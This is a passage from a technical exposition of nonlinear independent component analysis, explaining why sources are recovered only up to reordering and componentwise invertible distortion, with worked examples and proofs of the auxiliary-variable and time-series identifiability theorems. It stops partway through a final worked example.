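# Permutation, sign and componentwise indeterminacy in nonlinear independent component analysis

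## The model, and what it means to recover sources up to a class of changes

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of statistical methods for recovering hidden variables, called sources, from measurements that mix them. In the standard example, the cocktail party problem, several people talk at once, several microphones each record a blend of the voices, and the task is to recover each voice from the recordings alone. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. In the original, linear version, each measurement is a weighted sum of the sources. Nonlinear ICA allows the sources to be mixed by an unknown nonlinear function.

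Darmois and Skitovich proved the theorems behind the linear version in the early 1950s, and Comon used them to develop a theory of source separation in 1994. Progress on the nonlinear version took much longer because independence alone does not determine the sources when the mixing is nonlinear. From the mid-2010s on, researchers proved that some extra information, such as the time order of the observations or a label attached to each one, is enough to separate the sources. Even then, the sources are recovered in an arbitrary order, with an unknown invertible function applied to the values of each one. If a source is a temperature, for example, the recovered coordinate may track it without being in degrees, or may fall when the temperature rises.

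### The model

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) give the usual model in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*. The n sources s = (s_1, ..., s_n) are independent, so their joint density is the product of their separate densities, p(s) = p_1(s_1) · ... · p_n(s_n). A smooth, invertible mixing function f turns them into an observation x = f(s), which also has n components. The analyst sees only x, without knowing f or the densities, and looks for an unmixing function g whose outputs g(x), the recovered coordinates, can be used in place of the sources.

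A small example makes this concrete. Two machines in a workshop draw power s_1 and s_2. The draws are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, that is, with density e^(−s) for s > 0: small draws are common and large ones rare. One instrument registers the total. The other responds to the square of the first draw less the second:

x_1 = s_1 + s_2,  x_2 = s_1² − s_2.

Draws of (1, 2) give readings of (3, −1), and draws of (2, 1) give (3, 3). Anyone who knew these formulas could undo the mixing by solving the quadratic x_1 + x_2 = s_1 + s_1² for its single positive root s_1, then computing s_2 = x_1 − s_1. The analyst has only a long list of readings. If the readings are independent of one another and all follow the same distribution, even an endless list determines only the distribution of x. Recovering the sources therefore depends on how many different combinations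 of mixing function and source densities produce that distribution.

### Identifiable, and up to what

A model is identifiable in the strict sense if two different settings of its parameters never give the observations the same distribution. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, use a simulated coin as an example of a model that fails this condition. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so we can recover this ratio from the tosses but not μ and σ separately. For example, no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. As Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, this is a property of the model, and a better estimation method would not help.

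ICA cannot meet the strict standard, if only because the model does not fix the order of the sources. Theorists therefore choose in advance a set of changes that they will tolerate. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) defines identifiability by comparing any two models in the class under study, with mixing functions f and f′, that give x the same distribution. The map h = f′⁻¹ ∘ f takes the sources in the first model to the sources that the second model assigns to the same observation. The class is identifiable up to a set of changes S if every such h belongs to S. The set has to be a group, which means that combining two tolerated changes, or undoing one, must give another tolerated change. Otherwise "the same up to S" would not sort the models into separate equivalence classes. The definition constrains h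 only at values that the sources actually take, and it applies to a real analysis only if the true model lies in the class and the data are plentiful.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists three standard choices of S and illustrates them with an electrical circuit. The table uses two of the circuit's variables, the ambient temperature T and the current I.

| Tolerated changes | What h does to two sources, apart from reordering | Example |
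|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | (a·s_1, b·s_2), with a and b not zero | (2T, 0.5·I) |
| Permutation and componentwise invertible transformation | (h_1(s_1), h_2(s_2)), with h_1 and h_2 invertible | (tanh T, ∛I) |
| Any invertible affine map | A·s + b, with A an invertible matrix | each coordinate blends T and I |

In the first two rows, each recovered coordinate depends on only one source. The third row preserves all the information but does not separate any of the sources. Nonlinear ICA aims for the second row because independence cannot reveal a distortion applied to each source separately. As Gresele and colleagues note, if s_1 and s_2 are independent, then h_1(s_1) and h_2(s_2) are too, for any functions h_1 and h_2.

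Experiments on simulated data, where the true sources are known, mostly report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) defines it as the average absolute correlation between sources and recovered coordinates, under the one-to-one pairing that makes this average largest. The MCC runs from 0 to 1. The common version uses Pearson correlation and reaches 1 only if each coordinate is an affine function of its source (a·s + b, a change of unit and zero point). Joshi and colleagues point out that a version with rank correlation also suits nonlinear distortions, provided they are monotone.

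### The linear case

In linear ICA the mixing function is an invertible matrix, x = A·s. Let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Column by column, the observation is

x = s_1·(2, 1) + s_2·(1, 3).

Now multiply the first source by ten and divide the first column by ten:

x = (10·s_1)·(0.2, 0.1) + s_2·(1, 3).

The two lines agree for every observation, so no data could favour one over the other. The factor could also be −1, which flips the sign of the source and of its column, and the two terms can appear in either order. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, combines these changes in one identity, A·s = (A·P·Λ)·(Λ⁻¹·P⁻¹·s), where P is a permutation matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix of scale factors. If the model includes a constant offset, a shift can also move from a source into the offset. Practitioners usually set the variance of every source to 1, which leaves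 only order and sign undetermined, but this is a convention, and the true variances remain unknown.

Comon's theorem guarantees that no other indeterminacy remains, provided that at most one source is Gaussian. This condition comes from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states it, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that enters both is Gaussian. Suppose an unmixing matrix has produced independent outputs. Any source that enters two of them must then be Gaussian, so there is at most one such source. But if two outputs had exactly one source in common, their covariance would be the product of that source's two coefficients and its variance, which is not zero, so the outputs would not be independent. Hence no source enters two outputs,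 and each output is a single source times a constant.

The argument fails when both sources are Gaussian. If each has variance 1, their joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating them doesn't change it. The rotated sources (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2 are again independent Gaussians, and a mixing matrix that includes the reverse rotation yields exactly the same data. The covariances of x supply only three numbers for the four entries of A, which leaves the rotation angle undetermined. If the sources are non-Gaussian, the shape of their distributions determines the angle. For example, if s_1 and s_2 are uniform between −1 and 1, their sum can be close to its maximum of 2 only when both are close to 1, which makes their difference close to 0. The sum and difference are therefore dependent, so a linear method can reject that rotation.

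### Why independence is not enough for nonlinear mixtures

In *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures*, Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues (2003) distinguish two reasons why independent outputs need not be the sources. One is the componentwise distortion already described. The other, which they rate as more serious, is that a nonlinear function can mix two independent variables and still produce independent outputs. This never happens with linear mixtures of non-Gaussian sources, but there are procedures for constructing nonlinear functions that do it.

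The oldest recipe is due to Darmois. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, developed the theory further and showed that without a limit on the mixing functions there are always infinitely many solutions. Start by keeping x_1. Then replace x_2 by its rank among all observations that have the same x_1:

z_2 = P(X_2 ≤ x_2 | X_1 = x_1).

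Within each such slice, ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of x_2 in that slice. This means z_2 has the same distribution in every slice, so it is independent of x_1. With a third measurement, z_3 is the rank of x_3 among observations that share both x_1 and x_2, and so on up to z_n.

For the workshop the recipe has a closed form. The joint density of the two draws is e^(−s_1)·e^(−s_2) = e^(−(s_1 + s_2)), which is constant along every line on which the total is constant. Among all moments with the same total, then, s_1 spreads evenly between 0 and that total. On such a line x_2 equals s_1² + s_1 − x_1, which rises with s_1, so ranking by x_2 amounts to ranking by s_1. The result is

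z_2 = s_1 / (s_1 + s_2),

the first machine's share of the total. Total and share are independent, and neither is a source. The share is one third at draws of (1, 2) and again at (2, 4), although the first machine's draw has doubled; at (1, 4) it falls to one fifth, although the first machine has not changed at all.

The total and the share are not exponentially distributed, but the analyst can transform each one separately to make it so. The results, t_1 = x_1 − ln(1 + x_1) and t_2 = ln(1 + s_1/s_2), are independent, and both follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, just as the true sources do. A rival model with t_1 and t_2 as its sources has the right source densities, an invertible mixing function and the right distribution of x, so the analyst could not rule it out even by knowing the source densities exactly. The analyst could also start with any other suitable function of the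 two readings, call it a source, and build a partner for it in the same way. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, on independence alone, any of the measured variables could count as an independent component.

A different construction takes the sources themselves and moves their values around without altering their distribution. Gresele and colleagues write it as

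a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F,

to be read from right to left. F replaces each source by its cumulative probability, the fraction of values that lie below it. Φ⁻¹ replaces that probability by the value at the same position in a standard Gaussian distribution. The sources are now independent standard Gaussians, and R can rotate them without any effect on their joint density. Φ and F⁻¹ then carry the rotated values back to the original scale.

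When both machines draw 1.84, a value that 84 per cent of draws fall below, the corresponding Gaussian point is (1, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees takes it to (0, 1.41), and mapping back to the original scale gives (0.69, 2.54). If the first machine stays at 1.84 and the second drops to 0.17, the Gaussian point is (1, −1). The same rotation takes it to (1.41, 0), and mapping back gives (2.54, 0.69). The first coordinate has therefore risen from 0.69 to 2.54 although the first machine's value did not change. Every angle except a multiple of 90 degrees gives another such false solution, so these solutions form a continuum. Multiples of 90 degrees are harmless because they only swap or reverse the axes.

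The rotation ambiguity that linear ICA avoids by assuming non-Gaussian sources is therefore the general case in nonlinear ICA. A general nonlinear mixing function can include converting the sources to the Gaussian scale, rotating them and converting them back, so assuming non-Gaussian sources no longer rules out a rotation. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*, point out that the usual variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data into a few hidden variables and rebuilds the data from them, assumes independent Gaussian hidden variables from the outset. These variables can be rotated without any conversion, and nothing guarantees that a single one means anything by itself.

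A componentwise distortion does far less damage. If a method returned s_1³ and e^(s_2) for the workshop, the first coordinate would still depend only on the first machine, and someone who learned the distortion could undo it on that axis alone. By contrast, no function of the share of the total alone recovers s_1. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) calls the componentwise indeterminacy trivial compared with the basic non-uniqueness, and likens it to the free scale factor in the linear case. That is fair if the goal is separation, but less obviously fair if someone wants to read a value off the axis.

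### Auxiliary variables

Both constructions assume that the observations are independent and identically distributed. Many data sets have more structure than this, which an auxiliary variable u can describe. This is an extra observed quantity on which the source distributions depend, such as the time segment of a recording, the previous observation or a class label. The sources now have to be independent only given u, so that p(s | u) = p_1(s_1 | u) · ... · p_n(s_n | u), while the mixing function is the same for all u. A false solution is then much harder to construct, because a single unmixing function has to produce independent outputs at every value of u.

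Suppose the workshop runs a day shift and a night shift, and u records which. By day everything is as before. At night the first machine draws 3 on average, while the second stays at 1. High totals at night come mostly from the first machine, so its share tends to be larger when the total is larger. Total and share are independent by day but dependent at night, so the analyst can rule them out as the sources. If both averages had tripled, the night-time density would still have been constant along the lines of equal total. Total and share would then have been independent on both shifts, and the analyst could not have ruled them out. An auxiliary variable therefore has to affect the sources differently from one another, and the separation theorem specifies how differently and over how many values of u.

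## How an auxiliary variable separates the sources

The day and night shifts rule out the total and the share as sources, but another false pair survives both shifts. Let φ be the angle 90° · (1 − e^(−s_2)), and take

c_1 = s_1 · sin² φ,  c_2 = s_1 · cos² φ.

c_1 and c_2 always add up to the first machine's draw, and the second machine's draw affects only how that sum divides between them. Each depends on both machines, but a property of Gaussian variables makes them independent of each other within each shift. If a point in the plane has two independent standard Gaussian coordinates, half its squared distance from the origin follows the exponential distribution with mean 1, and its direction is uniform and independent of that distance. By day, s_1 is distributed like half the squared distance and φ like the direction, so c_1 and c_2 are distributed like half the squares of the two coordinates,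 which are independent. (φ needs to cover only a quarter circle because squaring removes the coordinates' signs.) At night s_1 is three times as large on average, which corresponds to stretching the plane equally in all directions, so the coordinates remain independent. A rival model with c_1 and c_2 as its sources therefore gives the readings the correct distribution on both shifts.

So two values of u are too few here. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a general theorem about what is enough. They require the mixing function f and its inverse to have continuous second derivatives. In logarithms, the independence of the sources given u reads

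log p(s | u) = q_1(s_1, u) + ... + q_n(s_n, u),

where q_i is the log density of source i given u. The sources may still be dependent when u is ignored. If both machines worked harder at night, for instance, a high draw on one would make it likelier that it was night, and so make a high draw on the other likelier too.

### A classifier for shuffled pairs

The method that goes with the theorem, generalized contrastive learning, turns the search for an unmixing function into a classification task. The analyst makes two copies of the data. One keeps the real pairs (x, u). In the other, a random shuffle of the u column gives each observation a value u* that has nothing to do with it. A neural network then learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. It computes a score r(x, u) and assigns the pair a probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)) of being real. The score must have the form

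r(x, u) = ψ_1(h_1(x), u) + ... + ψ_n(h_n(x), u).

The network jointly learns the functions h_i, which produce the recovered coordinates, and the functions ψ_i, each of which combines u with a single coordinate. Without this restriction to a single coordinate, a network could score the pairs just as well from any invertible mixture of the sources.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is the log density of real pairs minus the log density of shuffled pairs. Since the shuffled u* is independent of x, this equals log p(x | u) − log p(x).

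Suppose the two shifts in the workshop are equally long. A first draw of 3 has density 0.050 by day, 0.123 at night and 0.086 over both shifts together. If such an observation is paired with the label "day", the best score is ln(0.050/0.086) = −0.55, and the pair is real with probability 0.37. With the label "night", the probability is 0.59. The second machine has the same density on both shifts, so that density cancels out of the ratio and does not affect the score. This method therefore cannot recover a source that u does not affect, since ψ_2 can be zero and h_2 can be s_2, the total power, or anything else that keeps h invertible.

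### The proof

Let g = f⁻¹ be the true unmixing function. The density of x is the density of the sources at g(x), multiplied by the factor |det J_g(x)| by which g stretches or shrinks volume near x. Here J_g is the Jacobian of g, the matrix of its first derivatives. Hence

log p(x | u) = Σ q_i(g_i(x), u) + log |det J_g(x)|,
log p(x) = log p_s(g(x)) + log |det J_g(x)|,

where p_s is the density of the sources when u is ignored. The volume term is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the best score:

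Σ ψ_i(h_i(x), u) = Σ q_i(g_i(x), u) − log p_s(g(x)).

This argument has a small gap. If the sources are dependent when u is ignored, log p_s is not a sum of one-source terms, so the left-hand side cannot match it even when the h_i are the true sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues fix this in a later theorem by adding a free term a(x) to the score. The rest of the proof is unaffected because a(x) does not depend on u.

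Now describe everything in terms of the recovered coordinates y = h(x). The theorem assumes that h is invertible, so the true sources are functions of y. Call these functions v, so that s = v(y). The aim is to show that each v_i depends on only one coordinate of y. In the new variables,

Σ ψ_i(y_i, u) = Σ q_i(v_i(y), u) − log p_s(v(y)).

Differentiate both sides with respect to y_1, and then with respect to y_2. The left-hand side vanishes, because no ψ_i contains both. With two sources, this leaves

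q_1″ · (∂_1v_1)(∂_2v_1) + q_2″ · (∂_1v_2)(∂_2v_2) + q_1′ · ∂_1∂_2v_1 + q_2′ · ∂_1∂_2v_2 = R(y).

Here q_i′ and q_i″ are the first and second derivatives of q_i with respect to the source, ∂_1 and ∂_2 are derivatives with respect to y_1 and y_2, and R(y) collects the terms from log p_s.

At a fixed point y, only q_1′, q_2′, q_1″ and q_2″ change with u. The two products and the two mixed derivatives of v stay the same, so each value of u gives a linear equation in the same four unknowns. Subtracting the equation for u_0 from the equations for four other values, u_1 to u_4, cancels R(y) and leaves four homogeneous linear equations in those unknowns. If their 4×4 coefficient matrix is invertible, all four unknowns must be zero.

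The same argument works for n sources. Each pair of coordinates gives one equation in 2n unknowns, and 2n+1 values of u turn that equation into an invertible 2n×2n system. With five sources, there are ten pairs, each with ten unknowns, and eleven values of u.

Since (∂_1v_1)(∂_2v_1) = 0, the first source depends on at most one of the two coordinates near the point y to first order, and the same holds for the second source. Each row of the Jacobian of v therefore has at most one non-zero entry. It has exactly one, because v has a smooth inverse and so its Jacobian cannot have a row of zeros. The non-zero entry is also in the same column at every point. The entries vary continuously, so for it to change columns the whole row would have to be zero somewhere, and the Jacobian would be singular there.

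The proof shows that each source is an invertible function of exactly one recovered coordinate. It does not determine the shape of that function, because the equations force certain products of derivatives to be zero but hold for any value of the remaining derivative.

The result also implies identifiability in the sense defined earlier. Suppose a second mixing function f′, with its own source densities, gives x the same distribution at every value of u. The inverse of f′ then also yields a best possible classifier, so the proof applies with h = f′⁻¹. The sources of the two models can therefore differ only by a permutation and a componentwise invertible transformation.

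### How much the auxiliary variable has to vary

The invertible matrix comes from the assumption of variability. For each point y, collect the first and second derivatives of the log densities in a vector

w(y, u) = (q_1′, ..., q_n′, q_1″, ..., q_n″).

The theorem assumes that for every y there are 2n+1 values of u, written u_0, …, u_2n, for which the 2n differences w(y, u_j) − w(y, u_0) are linearly independent. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe this as the only condition of the theorem that they cannot call weak or natural.

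This example has two Gaussian sources and five operating conditions. In the baseline condition u_0, both sources have mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the other four conditions changes either the mean or the variance of one source.

| Condition | Change from the baseline | Difference in (q_1′, q_2′, q_1″, q_2″) |
|---|---|---|
| u_1 | mean of source 1 rises to 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| u_2 | mean of source 2 rises to 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
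| u_3 | variance of source 1 falls to ½ | (−y_1, 0, −1, 0) |
| u_4 | variance of source 2 falls to ½ | (0, −y_2, 0, −1) |

The determinant of these four vectors is 1 at every point, so the assumption holds. It would fail if only the means changed, because the last two entries would always be zero. It would also fail if only the variances changed, because every difference would be a combination of (y_1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, y_2, 0, 1), giving at most two independent directions however many values u took. The assumption therefore requires u to alter the densities in enough different ways, and extra values of u do not help if they all alter them in the same way. A yes-or-no label can never satisfy the assumption, since even two sources require five values of u.

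A second theorem in the same paper puts this in terms of exponential families. A source belongs to an exponential family of order k if u alters its log density through a sum of k terms, each the product of a function of the source (a sufficient statistic) and a coefficient that depends on u. A Gaussian source has order 1, with statistic s², if only its variance changes, and order 2, with statistics s and s², if its mean changes too. At order 1 the assumption of variability always fails, because n sources supply n directions and the proof requires 2n. At higher orders it holds for almost any choice of coefficients that vary freely, provided that the statistics of each source differ enough in their first and second derivatives. Gaussian sources with changing mean and variance can meet this condition, because the derivatives of s are (1, 0) and those of s² are (2s, 2), which are not proportional,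 and the example in the table meets the assumption of variability. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that the condition excludes such sources as too simple, but this does not follow from the condition itself.

Sources of order 1 need a different theorem, which requires the n coefficients to vary independently over n+1 values of u. The classifier then recovers the sufficient statistics up to multiplication by an invertible matrix and addition of a constant. The proof is shorter than the general one. Subtracting the scores at different values of u removes everything that does not depend on u and leaves a system of linear equations in the statistics.

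The workshop is such a case, because an exponential distribution with a changing mean has order 1 and its statistic is the source itself. Suppose there is also a weekend shift, on which the first machine draws 1 on average and the second draws 3. The three shifts then satisfy the condition, so each recovered feature is a weighted sum of s_1 and s_2 plus a constant. Linear ICA within any one shift can recover the sources from these sums, since exponential sources are not Gaussian. The weekend shift also rules out the false pair c_1, c_2, because φ no longer spreads evenly over its range and the pair becomes dependent. Three shifts are enough here even though the assumption of variability fails, so that assumption is sufficient for separation but not necessary.

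### Where the auxiliary variable can come from

Computing u from the observation itself breaks the model. Suppose u is the reading of the workshop's first instrument, x_1 = s_1 + s_2. If the total is 3, a first draw of 1 means the second is exactly 2, so the sources are not independent given u. They are also dependent given a coarser label, such as whether the total is below 2. When it is, a first draw of 1.9 leaves less than 0.1 for the second machine. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the same sum as their example and also give a general argument. A label computed from x adds no information to the values of x, so if it could separate the sources, it would do so even for independent, identically distributed observations, which contradicts Darmois's construction.

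The auxiliary variable therefore has to provide information from elsewhere. Besides time and class labels, the paper suggests the position of a pixel in an image, the soundtrack that goes with a video, or the stimulus shown during a brain recording. A class label can be useful even when classification isn't the goal. For example, a scientist may already know which treatment each patient received and want to learn the structure of the data. In every case, the theorem assumes that the sources are independent given u.

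### Consecutive observations

In a time series, the previous observation x(t−1) can serve as u. It is a separate measurement, so the objection to labels computed from x(t) does not apply. Hyvarinen and Morioka (2017), in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, had already used this idea in permutation-contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish real pairs (x(t), x(t−1)) from pairs (x(t), x(t*)), where t* is a random time. The network's score is a sum of terms B_i(h_i(x(t)), h_i(x(t−1))), so each term combines a recovered coordinate only with its own past value. In a 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain informally why this should work. The sources are independent of one another at all time lags, which gives many more constraints than independence at a single moment, and the simplest description of how the data evolve treats each source separately.

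The conditions for the proof concern the joint density p_i(a, b) of two consecutive values of a source. Write

ω_i(a, b) = ∂² log p_i(a, b) / ∂a ∂b.

ω_i is zero everywhere exactly when consecutive values are independent. The first condition, uniform dependence, is stronger than ordinary dependence because it requires ω_i to be continuous and non-zero everywhere. The second condition excludes sources that Hyvarinen and Morioka call quasi-Gaussian, for which ω_i(a, b) = c·α(a)·α(b) for some constant c and function α.

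The proof shows what these conditions are for. As before, v takes the recovered coordinates to the true sources, and J is its Jacobian. Differentiate the best score once with respect to a current coordinate and once with respect to a previous one. Every term that involves a single time vanishes, leaving

J(y)ᵀ · Ω · J(y′) = a diagonal matrix,

where y and y′ are the recovered coordinates at the two times and Ω is the diagonal matrix of the values ω_i(s_i, s_i′). Three versions of this equation, for the pairs (y, y′), (y, y) and (y′, y′), combine so as to eliminate J(y′). The result is that J(y)⁻¹ · Λ · J(y) is diagonal, where Λ is itself diagonal and has the entries

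λ_i = ω_i(s_i, s_i) · ω_i(s_i′, s_i′) / ω_i(s_i, s_i′)².

The columns of J(y) are therefore eigenvectors of Λ. If the λ_i are all different, every eigenvector of Λ lies along a coordinate axis, so each column of J(y) has a single non-zero entry. Uniform dependence keeps the denominators away from zero. In Moniri's slides on the paper, also titled *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources*, the last step of the proof is that the non-zero entries never change sign. Each source is thus a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function of its coordinate.

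For a source with non-Gaussian dependence, λ_i varies with the values of the source. Suppose each source equals half its previous value s_i′ plus random noise whose density is proportional to 1/cosh, a bell shape with heavier tails than the Gaussian. Then, when s_i = 0, λ_i = cosh²(s_i′/2), which is 1 if the previous value was 0 and 2.38 if it was 2. Two sources with identical distributions can therefore have different λ_i, because the proof can use a moment when their previous values differ. This improved on a 2014 result by Sprekeler and colleagues, which, according to Hyvärinen and colleagues, proved separation for nonlinear mixtures only when the sources had different autocorrelations.

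For Gaussian sources ω_i is constant, so λ_i = 1 for every source, however strongly it depends on its past. Every direction is then an eigenvector, so the argument places no constraint on J. The classifier can still undo the nonlinear part of the mixing, because a Gaussian source given its past belongs to an exponential family of order 1 whose statistic is the source itself. This leaves a linear mixture. If two Gaussian sources of variance 1 have the same autocorrelations, no method can separate them, because (s_1 + s_2)/√2 and (s_1 − s_2)/√2 are then independent of each other at every lag and have the same autocorrelations as the true sources. If the correlation between consecutive values is 0.9 for one source and 0.1 for the other, the first of these combinations has a covariance of 0.4 with the previous value of the second. Linear methods that use such lagged covariances can then complete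 the separation.

The exclusion also covers some sources that are not Gaussian in the usual sense. If a Gaussian time series passes through a smooth increasing function, such as an exponential, its histogram can be far from Gaussian while ω_i keeps the forbidden form, so a non-Gaussian histogram is no evidence that the condition holds. In the 2023 review, Hyvärinen and colleagues give a more useful test for sources that depend on their own previous value plus independent noise. The model is identifiable for such sources if that dependence is nonlinear or the noise is non-Gaussian.

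As first published, the second condition was too weak because it excluded only densities for which ω_i has the product form over the whole plane. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) suspected this in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, and *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* confirms it. A density can have the product form only on a strip of the plane, where λ_i is then constant, and the original proof did not cover this case. The corrected condition excludes the product form on every open region. Hälvä and colleagues prove a theorem with this condition that also allows one source to violate it in any given region and ω_i to be zero on thin sets. They show that a very simple source, which switches at random between two hidden states, satisfies the condition if the switching meets mild requirements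 and the source's densities in the two states are not proportional to each other on any interval.

Other theorems use different pairs. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* compares several time gaps, so the three factors in λ_i can come from different gaps. This separates some Gaussian sources without a linear remainder. If the correlation of a source decays as e^(−θ·gap), the ratio of ω_i at gap 2 to ω_i at gap 1 is 1/(2 cosh θ), which is 0.32 for θ = 1 and 0.13 for θ = 2. Sources whose correlations decay at different rates can therefore be distinguished even after nonlinear mixing. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) replaces consecutive times with two views of the same sources, one of them corrupted, and each view can have its own mixing function. Permutation-contrastive learning is the special case in which the corrupted view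 is the next moment in time, and the more general condition does not require uniform dependence.

The 2019 theorem also covers the time-series model, with u = x(t−1). It does not require uniform dependence, but it does require h to be invertible, which the 2017 theorem does not.

### The 2019 simulations

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested generalized contrastive learning on artificial data with known sources. In the first experiment, they placed five sources on a two-dimensional grid, with 65,536 data points. Each source was random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and its spread was larger in randomly placed patches of the grid. The auxiliary variable u was the position on the grid. A random three-layer neural network mixed the sources, and the researchers trained another three-layer network to unmix them. They then ran linear ICA on the trained network's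 outputs and correlated the results with the true sources. Generalized contrastive learning did about as well as time-contrastive learning, the method in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016) that trains a network to classify observations by time segment. The researchers aimed only to show that their framework includes something similar, and did not claim to outperform it.

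This experiment is a poor test of the general theorem, although it is presented as one. Because the position determines the spread σ_i(u), the log density of a source is −|s_i|/σ_i(u) plus a term that does not contain s_i. This is an exponential family of order 1, for which the assumption of variability cannot hold. The experiment also does not force h to be invertible, and it ends with a linear ICA step that the general theorem makes unnecessary. The result shows that the method can work outside the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

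The second experiment tested the order-1 theorem. The sources were time series cut into equal segments, with a different variance in each segment, and the segment number served as u. The researchers compared absolute values because the sign of a source remains unresolved in this family. They tried 10, 50, 100 and 300 segments, and performance was again similar to that of time-contrastive learning. All four settings exceed the six values of u that the theorem requires for five sources.

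## Why reordering and componentwise distortion remain

By the separation theorem, two models of the same data can differ at most by a reordering of the sources and an invertible distortion of each one. A stronger theorem might still show that the same data determine the order of the sources or the shape of the distortions. Ruling this out requires proving the converse, that if a model meets the theorem's assumptions, any reordering and any smooth enough invertible distortion of its sources gives another model that also meets them and produces the same data.

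### The converse, premise by premise

Start with sources s_1, ..., s_n and a mixing function f. For each source choose an invertible function φ_i that has three continuous derivatives and whose first derivative is never zero. A tilde marks whatever belongs to the new model:

s̃_i = φ_i(s_i),  f̃ = f ∘ φ⁻¹,

where φ applies φ_i to source i. The new mixing function undoes the distortion and then mixes as before.

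Both models produce the same data because f̃(s̃) = f(φ⁻¹(φ(s))) = f(s) = x. They match on every observation, not just in distribution, so collecting more data cannot help distinguish them.

Conditional independence also carries over, since separate functions of independent variables are independent. The log density of a new source is

q̃_i(s̃_i, u) = q_i(s_i, u) − log |φ_i′(s_i)|, with s_i = φ_i⁻¹(s̃_i).

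The last term accounts for stretching, because the density falls where φ_i spreads the values out. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* proves that the outputs are independent if and only if they equal the sources up to order and monotone scaling. Its proof calls the easy direction, that reordering and monotone scaling preserve independence, "clear". That is true, but the 2019 theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues has premises beyond independence. If a distortion could break one of them, the theorem would exclude that distortion and so identify the sources more precisely than it seems to.

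Smoothness and invertibility hold because f̃ and its inverse φ ∘ f⁻¹ are compositions of invertible functions with continuous second derivatives. This requires the slope of φ_i to be nonzero everywhere. For example, the cube s³ is invertible on the whole line, but its slope at 0 is zero, so the cube root is infinitely steep there and f̃ is not differentiable. The cube causes no problem for a source that is always positive, such as a machine's power draw. The third derivative of φ_i is needed only because q̃_i contains log |φ_i′| and the assumption of variability involves two derivatives of q̃_i.

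Variability takes a short calculation. To differentiate with respect to s̃_i, differentiate with respect to s_i and divide by φ_i′. The term log |φ_i′| does not contain u, so it cancels when we subtract the derivatives at u_0 from those at another value of u. If Δ denotes such a difference, then

Δq̃_i′ = Δq_i′ / φ_i′,
Δq̃_i″ = Δq_i″ / φ_i′² − Δq_i′ · φ_i″ / φ_i′³.

The vector w stacks the n first derivatives above the n second derivatives. With this ordering, the new difference vector is the old one multiplied by a block matrix with rows (D, 0) and (−E, D²), where D and E are diagonal with entries 1/φ_i′ and φ_i″/φ_i′³. This matrix is triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, 1/(φ_1′ · ... · φ_n′)³, which is not zero. The matrix is therefore invertible and preserves linear independence, so the same 2n+1 values of u satisfy the assumption in both models.

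The remaining premises, which concern the classifier, do not rule out componentwise distortion. A network that outputs φ_i(h_i(x)) instead of h_i(x), and undoes φ_i inside ψ_i, gives every pair the same score as the original network, so its error is the same on a data set of any size. A penalty on large weights may favour one version, but for reasons unrelated to the sources.

For reordering, suppose the new model lists the sources in a different order and f̃ restores the original order before mixing them. Every premise still holds because none depends on the order of the sources.

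The theorem about consecutive observations has the same converse. A distortion divides ω_i(a, b) by φ_i′(a) · φ_i′(b). If ω_i was non-zero everywhere, it remains so. If it had the forbidden form c·α(a)·α(b), it keeps that form, with α/φ_i′ in place of α. The extra factors cancel in λ_i, so the eigenvalues used in that theorem's proof do not change.

### An example with s³ + s

Take the two Gaussian sources and five operating conditions from the table in the previous section, and mix the sources by

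x_1 = s_1 + s_2²,  x_2 = s_1 + s_2 + s_2².

The difference x_2 − x_1 gives s_2, and then x_1 − s_2² gives s_1, so f and its inverse are both smooth. We can now distort both sources by φ(s) = s³ + s. Its slope, 3s² + 1, is never below 1, so its inverse is smooth, unlike the inverse of s³. We compute a reading from the new sources by solving s³ + s = s̃ for each one, which always has exactly one real solution, and putting the results into the old formulas.

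Sources of (1, 1) give the reading (2, 3). In the new model, the sources are (2, 2) and the reading is the same, since f̃(2, 2) = f(1, 1) = (2, 3). At s = 1, the slope of φ is 4 and its second derivative is 6. The matrix therefore divides each first-derivative entry by 4. It divides each second-derivative entry by 16 and then subtracts 6/64 = 3/32 of the corresponding old first-derivative entry.

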